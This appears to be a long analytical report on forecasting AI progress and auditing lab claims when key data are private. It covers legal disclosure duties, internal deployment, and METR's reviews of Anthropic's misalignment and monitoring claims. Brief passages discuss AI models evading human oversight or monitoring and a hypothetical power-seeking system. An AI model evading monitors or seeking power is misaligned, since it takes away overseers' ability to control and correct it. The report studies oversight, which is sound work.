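By that count, the ledger listed 4.3 percent of the flaws as fixed (217 ÷ 5,083). This is a reason to doubt any claim that finding flaws had already made most of the software safer, but it doesn't show that maintainers ignore 96 percent of reports. If every flaw took 120 days to fix and Anthropic had sent most of its reports in the last 100 days, the ledger would show few fixes even if no maintainer was unusually slow. The share of flaws fixed within, say, 90 days of the report would be a better measure,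 but calculating it requires a date for each report and each fix.

The ledger is still a company disclosure, and Anthropic decides what to include. But the maintainers know whether they received a report, and users of open-source software can see whether the code changed. For an influence campaign, most of the equivalent evidence is held by OpenAI, in its account records, and by the people it banned.

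### Comparing promises with documents

Outsiders can monitor compliance with laws and company promises in a more orderly way. They can list each duty, find the document that would show whether the company met it, and note who can read that document. Some duties will be too vague for anyone to judge.

Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies promised the US government that they would, among other things, test their models before release and protect the weights, the files that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight such commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

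The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security might still get one. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of how they guard their weights, though they could at least say whether an outside auditor has checked. Like the transparency scores for usage data, these scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct.

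Three newer sets of rules create more documents to check. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and its main duties begin on January 1, 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

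| Duty | Evidence | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53: publish a safety framework and follow it | The framework and the company's internal records | Anyone can read the framework, but few outsiders can see whether staff follow it |
| SB 53: publish a report when releasing a new frontier model | The report | Anyone |
| SB 53: assess catastrophic risks from internal use | Summaries sent to California's Office of Emergency Services | The state |
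| SB 53: report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | A report to the same office | The state, with anonymized totals for the public from 2027 |
| RAISE Act: report safety incidents within 72 hours | A report to New York State | The state, from 2027 |
| EU code: document each covered model's risks and safeguards | A report to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary |

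Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a safety framework, but usually not whether the company follows it. A leak, a lawsuit or a state investigation could produce that evidence. Some requirements are worded too loosely for anyone to settle whether a company met them, even with full access. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define the term, so two honest inspectors with the same logs could disagree about when the review was due.

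Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a law covers a particular model, because coverage depends partly on training compute. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and so needs extra safety measures. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed only the EU threshold.

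Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models were below the American thresholds. SB 53 doesn't require a public report when a developer releases a model below the law's threshold, however capable the model is. Someone relying on the inflated outside estimates could have accused Anthropic of breaking a duty it didn't have. Anthropic may still choose to publish such a report, but outsiders have to establish that the law covers a model before they can judge whether Anthropic complied.

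The state laws also might not last. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden a good deal of state law. A question about compliance in late 2027 needs a rule for what happens if Congress passes a similar bill.

### Models used only inside the lab

Labs use their newest models for their own research before releasing them, a practice called internal deployment. They may never release some of these models. The models can write code, run experiments and reach sensitive systems, so a failure could do damage before any customer has seen the model.

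California's SB 53 covers unreleased models mostly through confidential documents. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it notifies the state. The law requires a public report only when the developer makes a new frontier model available to others. A lab that keeps a model for its own staff can therefore comply without telling the public that the model exists.

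New York's law, as amended, follows California's closely. In the EU, a company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations, but most other duties depend on the company placing the model on the market. Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to a model that only the company's staff use. Any notification would go to the Commission, so it wouldn't immediately help a journalist or forecaster.

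According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, developers know a lot about their systems that governments and independent researchers don't, and commercial pressure discourages developers from sharing it. Outsiders can partly make up for this by testing released models, but they can't test internal ones.

Labs sometimes choose to publish more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes sections on unreleased models, on the review a model goes through before staff can use it, and on how Anthropic monitors internal use. The report covered models as of July 15, when Anthropic's most capable model was an internal one it called only "Model 2", which it considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders could not have learned this from benchmarks, though the information was already out of date when they read it.

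Four labs have also let an outside group examine them together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR declared that the companies hadn't redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A short statement like that at least lets readers know whether the missing material mattered.

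Data on internal models can change conclusions about the whole field. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could see one jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived and otherwise a steady pace of progress. Mowshowitz thinks this interpretation is hard to defend once Anthropic's recent internal models are included. Including them also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace.

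The higher figure comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic and has a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the difference may exist because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Neither explanation is easy to test without the labs' data.

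### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed as a best guess, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

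If risk is low because a model has limited abilities, it can rise with the next model, while good safeguards might continue to work. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic, however carefully they read it.

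Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its feedback didn't change any of their conclusions. So the public learned which way the hidden examples pointed but not what they were, and can't judge whether METR gave them too much or too little weight.

A second review, on AI's role in research, found another difference between the public and private versions. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also put the central estimate just below 2 but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording is consistent with that figure, but "about 2" would have given readers a much better idea of it.

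The exact number mattered because labs use thresholds to decide when they need stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Confidential review or publication

These reviews are good evidence that confidential access is useful. Without it, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the public account of its monitoring looked too favorable. Just preparing for outside review can also uncover problems. While collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first incident scan had missed.

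Labs also have good reasons not to publish everything. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid it. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace because the material "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious safety argument if faster progress is dangerous, but a company protecting a commercial secret would give the same reason, and readers can't tell from the redacted version which motive mattered more.

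More people can find mistakes in evidence that is published. METR publishes its time-horizon data, so an academic paper and a forum post could both challenge how it calculates the results. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can do the same with the redacted evidence. Expert reviewers do catch errors, and when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also found that the report's evidence didn't support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since. Anyone could have found the counting error if Anthropic had published the survey answers.

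Confidential review also concentrates a lot of trust in a few people. METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees to the 11-week investigation, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models for the work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the group is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff.

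Those ties are a reason for caution, but METR's published criticism makes it hard to dismiss the group as a mouthpiece. The more serious weakness is that METR depends on Anthropic's permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their findings.

Anthropic has since loosened some of its control. In October it began giving six METR staff about the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, and it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could still redact confidential information from the November assessment, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

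Confidential review currently gives outsiders more reliable information about claims on monitoring and internal models than the labs' own publications do. It works best when the reviewer can publish its conclusions freely and list what the company removed. Even then, the company decides which evidence the public sees. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. This would at least let someone with legal authority judge whether the redactions were justified.

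## How missing data changes which questions get asked

Outsiders probably can't settle a question about what a lab's unreleased models can do. A question about a benchmark score is much easier to settle, because the answer will appear on a public leaderboard. If most people who write forecasting questions choose the easier kind, then forecasters, and the journalists and officials who read their forecasts, could pay more attention to what labs and agencies publish than to what matters most.

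Some writers have said they drop questions they can't resolve. It is harder to show that missing data, rather than their own interests or habits, determines what they ask instead.

### Rigor and relevance

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigorous questions, whose answers people can check, preferably soon, and relevant ones, which bear on a decision somebody has to make. Rigor and relevance often conflict because the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act.

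Suppose a labor ministry worries that AI will displace large numbers of office workers by 2040. It could ask that question directly and wait until 2040 for the answer, or it could ask whether the number of customer service representatives will fall next year. Official statistics would answer the second question, but a fall could come from offshoring and would be weak evidence about 2040. Karger and colleagues recommend asking a mix of both.

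They deal mainly with answers that don't exist yet. Secrecy creates a similar problem when a lab has the answers but outsiders may never see them.

### Questions that writers leave out

In 2023, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list of questions about future AI progress. The list rates each question from one to three stars for importance and tags the three-star questions. One tag marks questions that would suit a forecasting tournament, and another marks similar-looking questions that might be impossible or too difficult to resolve.

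At least seven of the top-rated questions about the pace of progress got the second tag, for different reasons. Three ask how much the world, the US government or the Chinese government will spend on training AI models. Somebody will have records of much of that spending, but the authors warn that China "will probably not tell you directly". One asks how long AI will take to go from automating 15 percent of labor to 60 percent. Another asks how long a free, open-source AI will take to match the first AI that could automate 65 percent of labor. Estimating either would take a research project. The other two ask how likely a much larger model is to cause a catastrophe or to copy itself across the internet without permission. No lab has those probabilities on file, so more disclosure would answer only some of the seven questions.

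The authors admit that the boundary between the two tags is "fairly arbitrary". They considered a question about the computing power used in the largest training run suitable for a tournament. Labs often keep that figure secret, but an appointed "resolution council" could give its best estimate. They proposed the same method for a question about Chinese government spending, yet tagged it as unresolvable. They also suggested paying a forecasting group to answer the unresolvable questions, so the tag would keep these questions off the public platforms but wouldn't stop all work on them.

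The filter is more explicit in Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a market about a well-known 2025 scenario in which a leading American lab uses AI to speed up its own research, leading to much faster progress. The market's creator invited suggestions but ruled out questions that are "impossible to resolve accurately", such as whether OpenAI has a secret model helping with its research. The answer to that question would be some of the most useful evidence on whether the scenario is coming true.

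The market's creator also left out capital spending and power use because they weren't sure anyone could assess them for private companies and for AI as a whole. Outsiders can estimate both, at least roughly, so a question can go unasked because the writer doesn't know how to use the available data. The market also includes some questions that are hard to resolve, such as whether the mainstream view of AI will shift from hype to "the next big thing", so its creator was more willing to include vague questions than ones that seemed to need private data.

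In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and compared the topics with those of 265 long-range AI questions, about 95 percent of them from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

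| Topic | Questions from interviews | Questions from platforms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI capabilities and investment | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harm caused by AI | 20% | 7% |

The experts cared more about alignment and harm than about benchmark scores and investment, which are easier to observe. But the interviews were about extinction, and 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of it above 10 percent. A group of labor economists would probably have suggested different topics.

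McCaslin and colleagues also measured how informative the questions were, meaning how much the answer should change a person's estimate of extinction risk on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5 percent, and a warning sign has a 10 percent chance of appearing. The forecaster would raise the estimate to 14 percent if the sign appeared and lower it to 4 percent if it didn't, so the expected change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points. A far more alarming event might raise the estimate to 50 percent, but if it has a one in a thousand chance of happening, the expected change is only about 0.09 points.

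Eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities for most questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from the platforms. One person's answers made a single question look exceptionally informative. Without those answers, the ratio would be about six, assuming all eight people rated that question. McCaslin and colleagues point out that platforms don't try to maximize this measure, and that many of the platforms' popular questions interest people for their own sake.

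Even a well-designed question can depend on evidence that outsiders won't see. One of the more informative questions from the interviews is whether, by 2050, developers will have to disable an AI system at a cost of more than $5 million because it sought power, for example by taking control of financial accounts. A lab could disable such a system without telling anyone outside the company.

### How to audit a set of questions

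A reader can check a set of questions for this kind of bias by sorting them according to the evidence that will decide each one, whether it measures the quantity of interest or a proxy, and its country and sector. The table does this for the 18 questions from LEAP's first three surveys, all reproduced by Murphy and colleagues. It also covers 11 questions about 2025 from a public forecasting survey run by the AI Digest, a website and newsletter. Epoch AI reviewed the survey's results with its organizers.

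We coded the questions ourselves, using the first source named in each question, even if a fallback source might decide the answer. We counted a question as using a proxy if it relies on a number to represent something broader, such as a benchmark score to represent ability.

| Coded by | Category | LEAP (18) | AI Digest (11) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Public record, including published surveys | 10 | 1 |
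| | Tests of released models | 2 | 5 |
| | Company disclosure by labs | 0 | 5 |
| | Undisclosed lab data | 0 | 0 |
| | A vote of the panel | 3 | 0 |
| | None, because nobody will resolve it | 3 | 0 |
| Measure | The quantity itself | 7 | 1 |
| | A proxy | 9 | 10 |
| | Open-ended answers | 2 | 0 |
| Country | The US or American companies | 7 | 6 |
| | Any other single country | 0 | 0 |
| | The world, or no country | 11 | 5 |
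| Sector | AI itself | 7 | 10 |
| | A particular field outside AI | 5 | 0 |
| | The wider economy or society | 6 | 1 |

Some of these decisions are debatable. LEAP's question about drug discovery counts as direct because it asks what share of new drug sales comes from drugs discovered with AI. But the answer depends on drug companies describing how they used AI, so someone else could call it a proxy.

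No question in either set needs undisclosed lab data. That is unsurprising for questions that someone has to resolve from outside evidence, but six of LEAP's questions need no outside evidence, and none of those six is about what happens inside a lab either.

LEAP's ten public-record questions also make the public record look better than it is. Murphy and colleagues note that nobody officially reported figures for self-driving taxi trips, AI's electricity use or AI tutoring in schools when they wrote those questions. They calculated the taxi baseline themselves by dividing Waymo's 36,000 rides a day by an estimated 13.6 million ride-hailing trips, which gives 0.27 percent. They were willing to ask about important topics before the data existed, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that missing data determines what people ask.

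The AI Digest survey relies much more on proxies. Its organizers wanted to track a scenario in which AI automates AI research, so they chose five benchmarks related to that work. One of them, RE-Bench, consists of seven machine-learning problems. Epoch AI warns that such tasks are much tidier than real research, which can involve millions of lines of code, and that a good score wouldn't show that AI can automate research.

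Four other questions in the survey were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. Forecasters gave a 40 percent chance that the rating for persuasion would rise. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it rated, so that question couldn't be resolved, even if OpenAI still had evidence about how persuasive its models were.

Some forecasters had to predict what labs would choose to reveal as well as what their models could do. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, the median forecast for the best score was 62 percent, and the actual score was 82 percent. Epoch AI read a few dozen forecasters' explanations and found that many expected labs to avoid reporting high scores because such scores might bring more scrutiny.

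Even a benchmark that outsiders can run may have missing results. The final RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them.

Poor data can also make forecasts less accurate. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given a baseline of $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. If forecasters had expected the same growth from the newer baseline, they would have predicted:

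> $16 billion ÷ $4.7 billion × $6.4 billion = about $21.8 billion

The old baseline would therefore explain about 40 percent of the error. Most of the rest came from unexpectedly fast growth, which a better baseline wouldn't have revealed.

### Missing data, interest or habit

Question writers could prefer benchmarks for reasons unrelated to secrecy. They may find AI capabilities more interesting than school timetables. Benchmark scores also change quickly, so forecasters learn within months whether they were right. Writers may also reuse familiar questions. Murphy and colleagues took ideas partly from prediction platforms and their own earlier research. Both surveys include FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

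Missing data can't be the main reason LEAP lacks questions about harm, because some of the data are public. Murphy and colleagues give AI incidents as an example of the impacts LEAP should cover, and anyone can count entries in the AI Incident Database, but none of the first 18 questions is about incidents. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the project, the team explained that it usually studies risk in separate projects with people who know the subject well, and that it planned to include some risk questions later.

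For AI research inside labs, missing data is a more convincing explanation. The AI Digest's organizers were plainly interested in the subject, and so was the Forecasting Research Institute, which devoted LEAP's fourth survey to it in late 2025. The institute's published highlights cover a coding benchmark, junior hiring at technology companies, the value of AI companies per employee and data center capacity, but not how much of a lab's research AI performs. Both groups had to choose measures that outsiders could see.

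New disclosures are one way to tell these explanations apart. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing the share of its research that Claude leads. If missing data had been holding writers back, questions about AI's role in lab research should become more common afterward, compared with questions about subjects where the data didn't change. But writers might respond to the publicity around the announcement instead of the data.

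An experiment could test whether missing data changes which questions people ask. Researchers could give 100 question-writers the same list of subjects and tell a random half that an auditor would supply any lab figure they needed. If that half wrote many more questions about internal models than the other half, missing data would be part of the explanation. If both halves wrote mostly about benchmarks, interest or habit would be a more likely explanation. The researchers could also test for impatience by varying how soon the writers would get an answer.

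An easier method is for organizers to record every question they considered and why they rejected the ones they did. Outsiders could then count how many were rejected for lack of a source. A published survey normally contains only the questions that organizers kept, but the 2023 list comes close to a full record because it includes the questions its authors thought nobody could resolve.

### Clusters of indicators

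Karger and colleagues suggest replacing a question that nobody can settle for years with a cluster of short-term questions. Each short-term question should be closely related to the outcome that matters but not too closely related to the other questions in the cluster. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, tried a version of this in 2020. It wrote three scenarios for the AI industry and relations between the US and China, then broke them into smaller questions for a crowd of forecasters, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020).

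The approach works badly if the indicators share the same errors. Suppose five proxies are equally accurate and we average them. The typical error of the average, compared with that of a single proxy, is:

> √(1/5 + 4/5 × r)

r is the correlation between their errors. Averaging reduces the error by 55 percent if the errors are independent (r = 0), but by only 18 percent if r is 0.6.

LEAP's indicators of automated research are probably not independent of one another. Some of its forecasters argued that high company valuations and rapid data center construction were both signs of a bubble. If so, the two could rise together even if AI contributed little to the labs' research. A single reliable figure from inside a lab could help outsiders judge that contribution better than more measures of investor enthusiasm would.

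### Appointed panels and the LEAP scenario error

A panel can answer questions that no dataset covers, but its members may lack the same information that everyone else lacks. For example, a panel that relied on the inflated outside estimates of Claude's training compute could have marked an accurate forecast as wrong.

Murphy and colleagues mention that several LEAP members skip questions because they have inside information. This is a sensible precaution when there are prizes for accuracy, but it means that some of the people who know most about a subject don't answer questions about it.

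A different problem arises when forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can compete with the best human minds and sometimes surpass them. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress, so that a later vote could settle the answer.

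The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The first version of the white paper reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and another contributor, titotal, explained it in a post there.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90 percent of panelists to recognize it. If it doesn't, 20 percent will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of panelists choosing it is:

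> 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = about 36%

LEAP scores this kind of forecast by its squared error, so 36 percent is the best answer for that expert to give. Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23 percent would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4 percent chance:

> (23 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) = about 0.04

If the expert expected the whole panel to vote correctly, an answer of 23 percent would mean a 23 percent chance. Readers can't recover the probability without knowing how accurately each expert expected the panel to vote.

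It is also unclear which question each expert answered. The description was about three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some people may have estimated the chance of rapid progress, others the chance that "rapid" would win the vote, and others the share of votes it would get. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text to refer to the share of panelists, but the correction doesn't show how people had interpreted the original.

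The institute asked indirectly because experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct question hard to score. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's researchers, argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rest on several kinds of evidence. titotal accepts that the error doesn't invalidate the rest of the report, but regards the question as one of the report's few about AI progress in general. titotal proposes asking experts directly how likely each scenario is, then asking separate, scorable questions about the panel. This would take longer but distinguish an expert who doubts rapid progress from one who doubts the panel.

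A similar problem appeared in LEAP's eighth survey, in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance. The median forecast for the year the panel would agree, assuming it agrees at some point, was 2050.

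A heading in the institute's summary shortens this to a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050. It omits the panel's vote and the 20 percent chance that the vote never happens. Assuming the vote happens at all, experts put the chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80 percent chance that it ever happens gives 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall median would be in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of different answers, but the omission makes AGI seem several years closer.

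### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger and colleagues propose another method, reciprocal scoring, for questions that nobody can resolve soon. Organizers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If one team predicts that the other's median for the risk of some disaster will be 8 percent, and it is 10 percent, the first team learns within days that it was two points off. This is a form of intersubjective scoring, which judges forecasts against other people's opinions instead of events.

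The method should encourage honesty if each team expects the other to study the question carefully and report its best estimate. Organizers have to prevent the teams from agreeing on an answer in advance or settling on an easy guess, such as 50 percent. Karger and colleagues recommend also using the method on ordinary questions, so researchers can check whether people who predict each other well also predict events well.

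That check may not work for questions where everyone lacks the same data. Suppose the labs' records would justify a risk estimate of 20 percent, but both teams see only public benchmarks, settle on 5 percent, and get perfect scores. A forecaster who worked out the 20 percent figure would score worse by reporting it, unless the other team was likely to work it out too. The score measures how well forecasters understand informed opinion, so a good score can't make up for information that neither team has.

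### Sealed answers

For some questions, a lab could give an auditor the answer before forecasting begins. A platform could then ask whether the lab was using an unreleased model for most of its coding on a certain date. The auditor would check the lab's records, keep the result secret for two years, and then publish it. This would let the platform resolve the question about OpenAI's secret model without immediately telling competitors whether the model existed.

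The lab could also publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the sealed answer, so that nobody could change the answer unnoticed. If the answer were a whole percentage, readers could find it by hashing all 101 possibilities, so the lab would need to combine the answer with a long random string before hashing it, and reveal both at the end.

A hash can't show that the original answer was true, so the auditor would still need access to enough records to check it. Staff who knew the answer would have to stay out of any betting. The delay would also make the method less useful to officials, who would have only forecasts for two years. They would later learn which forecasters had been right about events inside labs.

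The lab would still decide whether to take part. It might agree to seal the share of code its models write but not the number of times a model evaded its monitoring. Forecasters would then get more questions about coding, and the lab, rather than the question-writer, would choose what to leave out.

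## Reporting that would make more questions answerable

Sealed answers depend on a lab agreeing to provide them. US lawmakers and economists have proposed more permanent arrangements, in which statistical agencies, labs, employers or listed companies would report on AI regularly. By July 2026, a bipartisan pair of senators was pushing for better data on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The main bills differ in who would report and whether reporting would be mandatory.

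| Bill | Who would report | Could they refuse? | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI DATA Act (S. 4742) | Federal statistical agencies | No | Introduced in 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) | AI companies and their contract customers | Yes | Introduced April 30, 2026, and sent to a Senate committee |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) | Listed companies and federal agencies | No | Introduced November 5, 2025, and sent to a Senate committee |
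| New York's S8706 | Listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees | No | Passed both houses by June 4, 2026, and still awaiting the governor on September 4 |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any federal bill that hasn't become law by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Government surveys and records

*The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) would make the Census Bureau ask businesses about AI adoption and its effects on workers every quarter for ten years. The Bureau has run this kind of survey supplement only twice, in the winters of 2023–24 and 2025–26. With a guaranteed series, a forecaster could write a question about 2030 and expect the data needed to resolve it to exist.

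The bill would also give a firm legal basis to several surveys that Congress has never expressly authorized, including the monthly survey of job openings, hires and layoffs. That would make them harder to cancel. It wouldn't stop the Bureau from changing its questions, as it did in 2025 and 2026, so Congress could also require the Bureau to run the old and new wordings side by side for a while.

Of Goldschlag's 11 recommendations, the most useful for disputes about young workers is to add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. These official tables show employment, hires and departures by industry, place and age. They come from the unemployment insurance records of millions of workers, so they don't have the small-sample problem of household surveys.

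The government could add the missing occupations to employment records in two ways. It could take them from tax returns, where people write in what they do, and match them to the records person by person. Researchers have already done much of the groundwork for that. Or states could collect occupations from employers along with their insurance reports, as Washington State has begun to do. This would make matching easy, but getting 50 states to use the same codes would be hard.

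If the tables included occupations, anyone could test whether the fall in young programmers' employment in ADP's payroll records also appears nationwide. The tables come out with a lag of about nine months, which Goldschlag considers fast enough to do without payroll firms' data. For faster figures, the agencies could add data from the National Directory of New Hires. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states pass the records on at least twice a month.

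None of this would show which employers use AI. Goldschlag therefore recommends linking firms' Census survey answers to the same employment records. Researchers could then compare hiring at firms that report using AI with hiring at firms that don't, without having to infer AI use from exposure scores. The survey of job openings could also ask firms how many people they hired or let go because of AI, though these self-reports will become less reliable over time.

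The national accounts also need to change. In Brookings' *Counting AI*, Makridis and Brynjolfsson point out that when a firm builds a model or prepares a dataset, accountants usually record most of the cost as an ordinary expense, not as investment. They want the government to track AI chips, data centers and research separately. The Bureau of Economic Analysis did something similar for the digital economy by publishing a satellite account, a set of extra tables linked to GDP. An AI version would give forecasters an agreed figure for AI investment, but it would still need a rule for servers that handle both AI and other work, such as payroll.

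### An index of how much AI people use

For the near term, Makridis and Brynjolfsson propose a Generative AI Intensity Index, which they credit to the policy group SeedAI. AI providers already meter their models' work for billing, and they would convert those measurements into "normalized token equivalents", a common unit for text, images and other output, and report totals by industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set the rules for counting. Surveys would supplement the index, much as the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow updates its estimate of economic growth whenever new data arrive.

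The index would measure intensity directly, which the Census question can't do. Employers wouldn't have to fill in anything. But a token is a poor unit of work when models keep changing. Suppose a law firm gives AI 1,000 tasks a month, and each one takes 2,000 tokens. The next model reasons at greater length and uses 10,000 tokens for the same task:

> Before: 1,000 tasks × 2,000 tokens = 2 million tokens
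> After: 1,000 tasks × 10,000 tokens = 10 million tokens

The index would rise fivefold even though the firm had given AI no extra work. An official might mistake this for the early warning that Makridis and Brynjolfsson hope the index will provide, and start retraining paralegals. NIST could reduce the problem by choosing a standard list of tasks, measuring how many tokens each new model needs for them, and adjusting the index accordingly, as statisticians adjust prices for inflation.

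The bigger disagreement is over who assigns customers to industries. Makridis and Brynjolfsson want labs to aggregate the data by industry before sharing it, so that no customer's records leave the lab. Goldschlag doubts that labs can do this. Industry codes are assigned to individual workplaces, but if a company with a head office, 12 factories and a chain of shops has one account, the lab may not be able to tell which of them sent the tokens.

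Labs could instead give customer records to a statistical agency. The Census Bureau already matches companies named on patents to its own records of nearly all US employers, and Goldschlag suggests doing the same with businesses that buy AI. A lab would send the Bureau each business customer's name, address and monthly use. The Bureau would find the business in its register, replace the name with a code, and add data on its industry, payroll and hiring. Outsiders would see only tables, but approved researchers could work with the matched records in the Bureau's secure centers.

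When most firms don't use AI, the Bureau should leave out doubtful matches, because matching an account to the wrong firm would distort the comparison more than leaving it unmatched. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 firms use AI, and their employment grows by 10 percent while the others don't grow at all. If the Bureau fails to recognize 4,000 of the users and counts them among the other firms, that group's growth rises to about 0.5 percent. The measured gap is then 9.5 points, close to the true 10. But if the Bureau also matches those accounts to 4,000 firms that don't use AI, the supposed users' average growth falls to 8 percent, and the gap to 7.5 points.

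The labs' records would also omit companies that use a model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud service. The Bureau would need the cloud providers' records too, or it would count some of the heaviest users as firms without AI.

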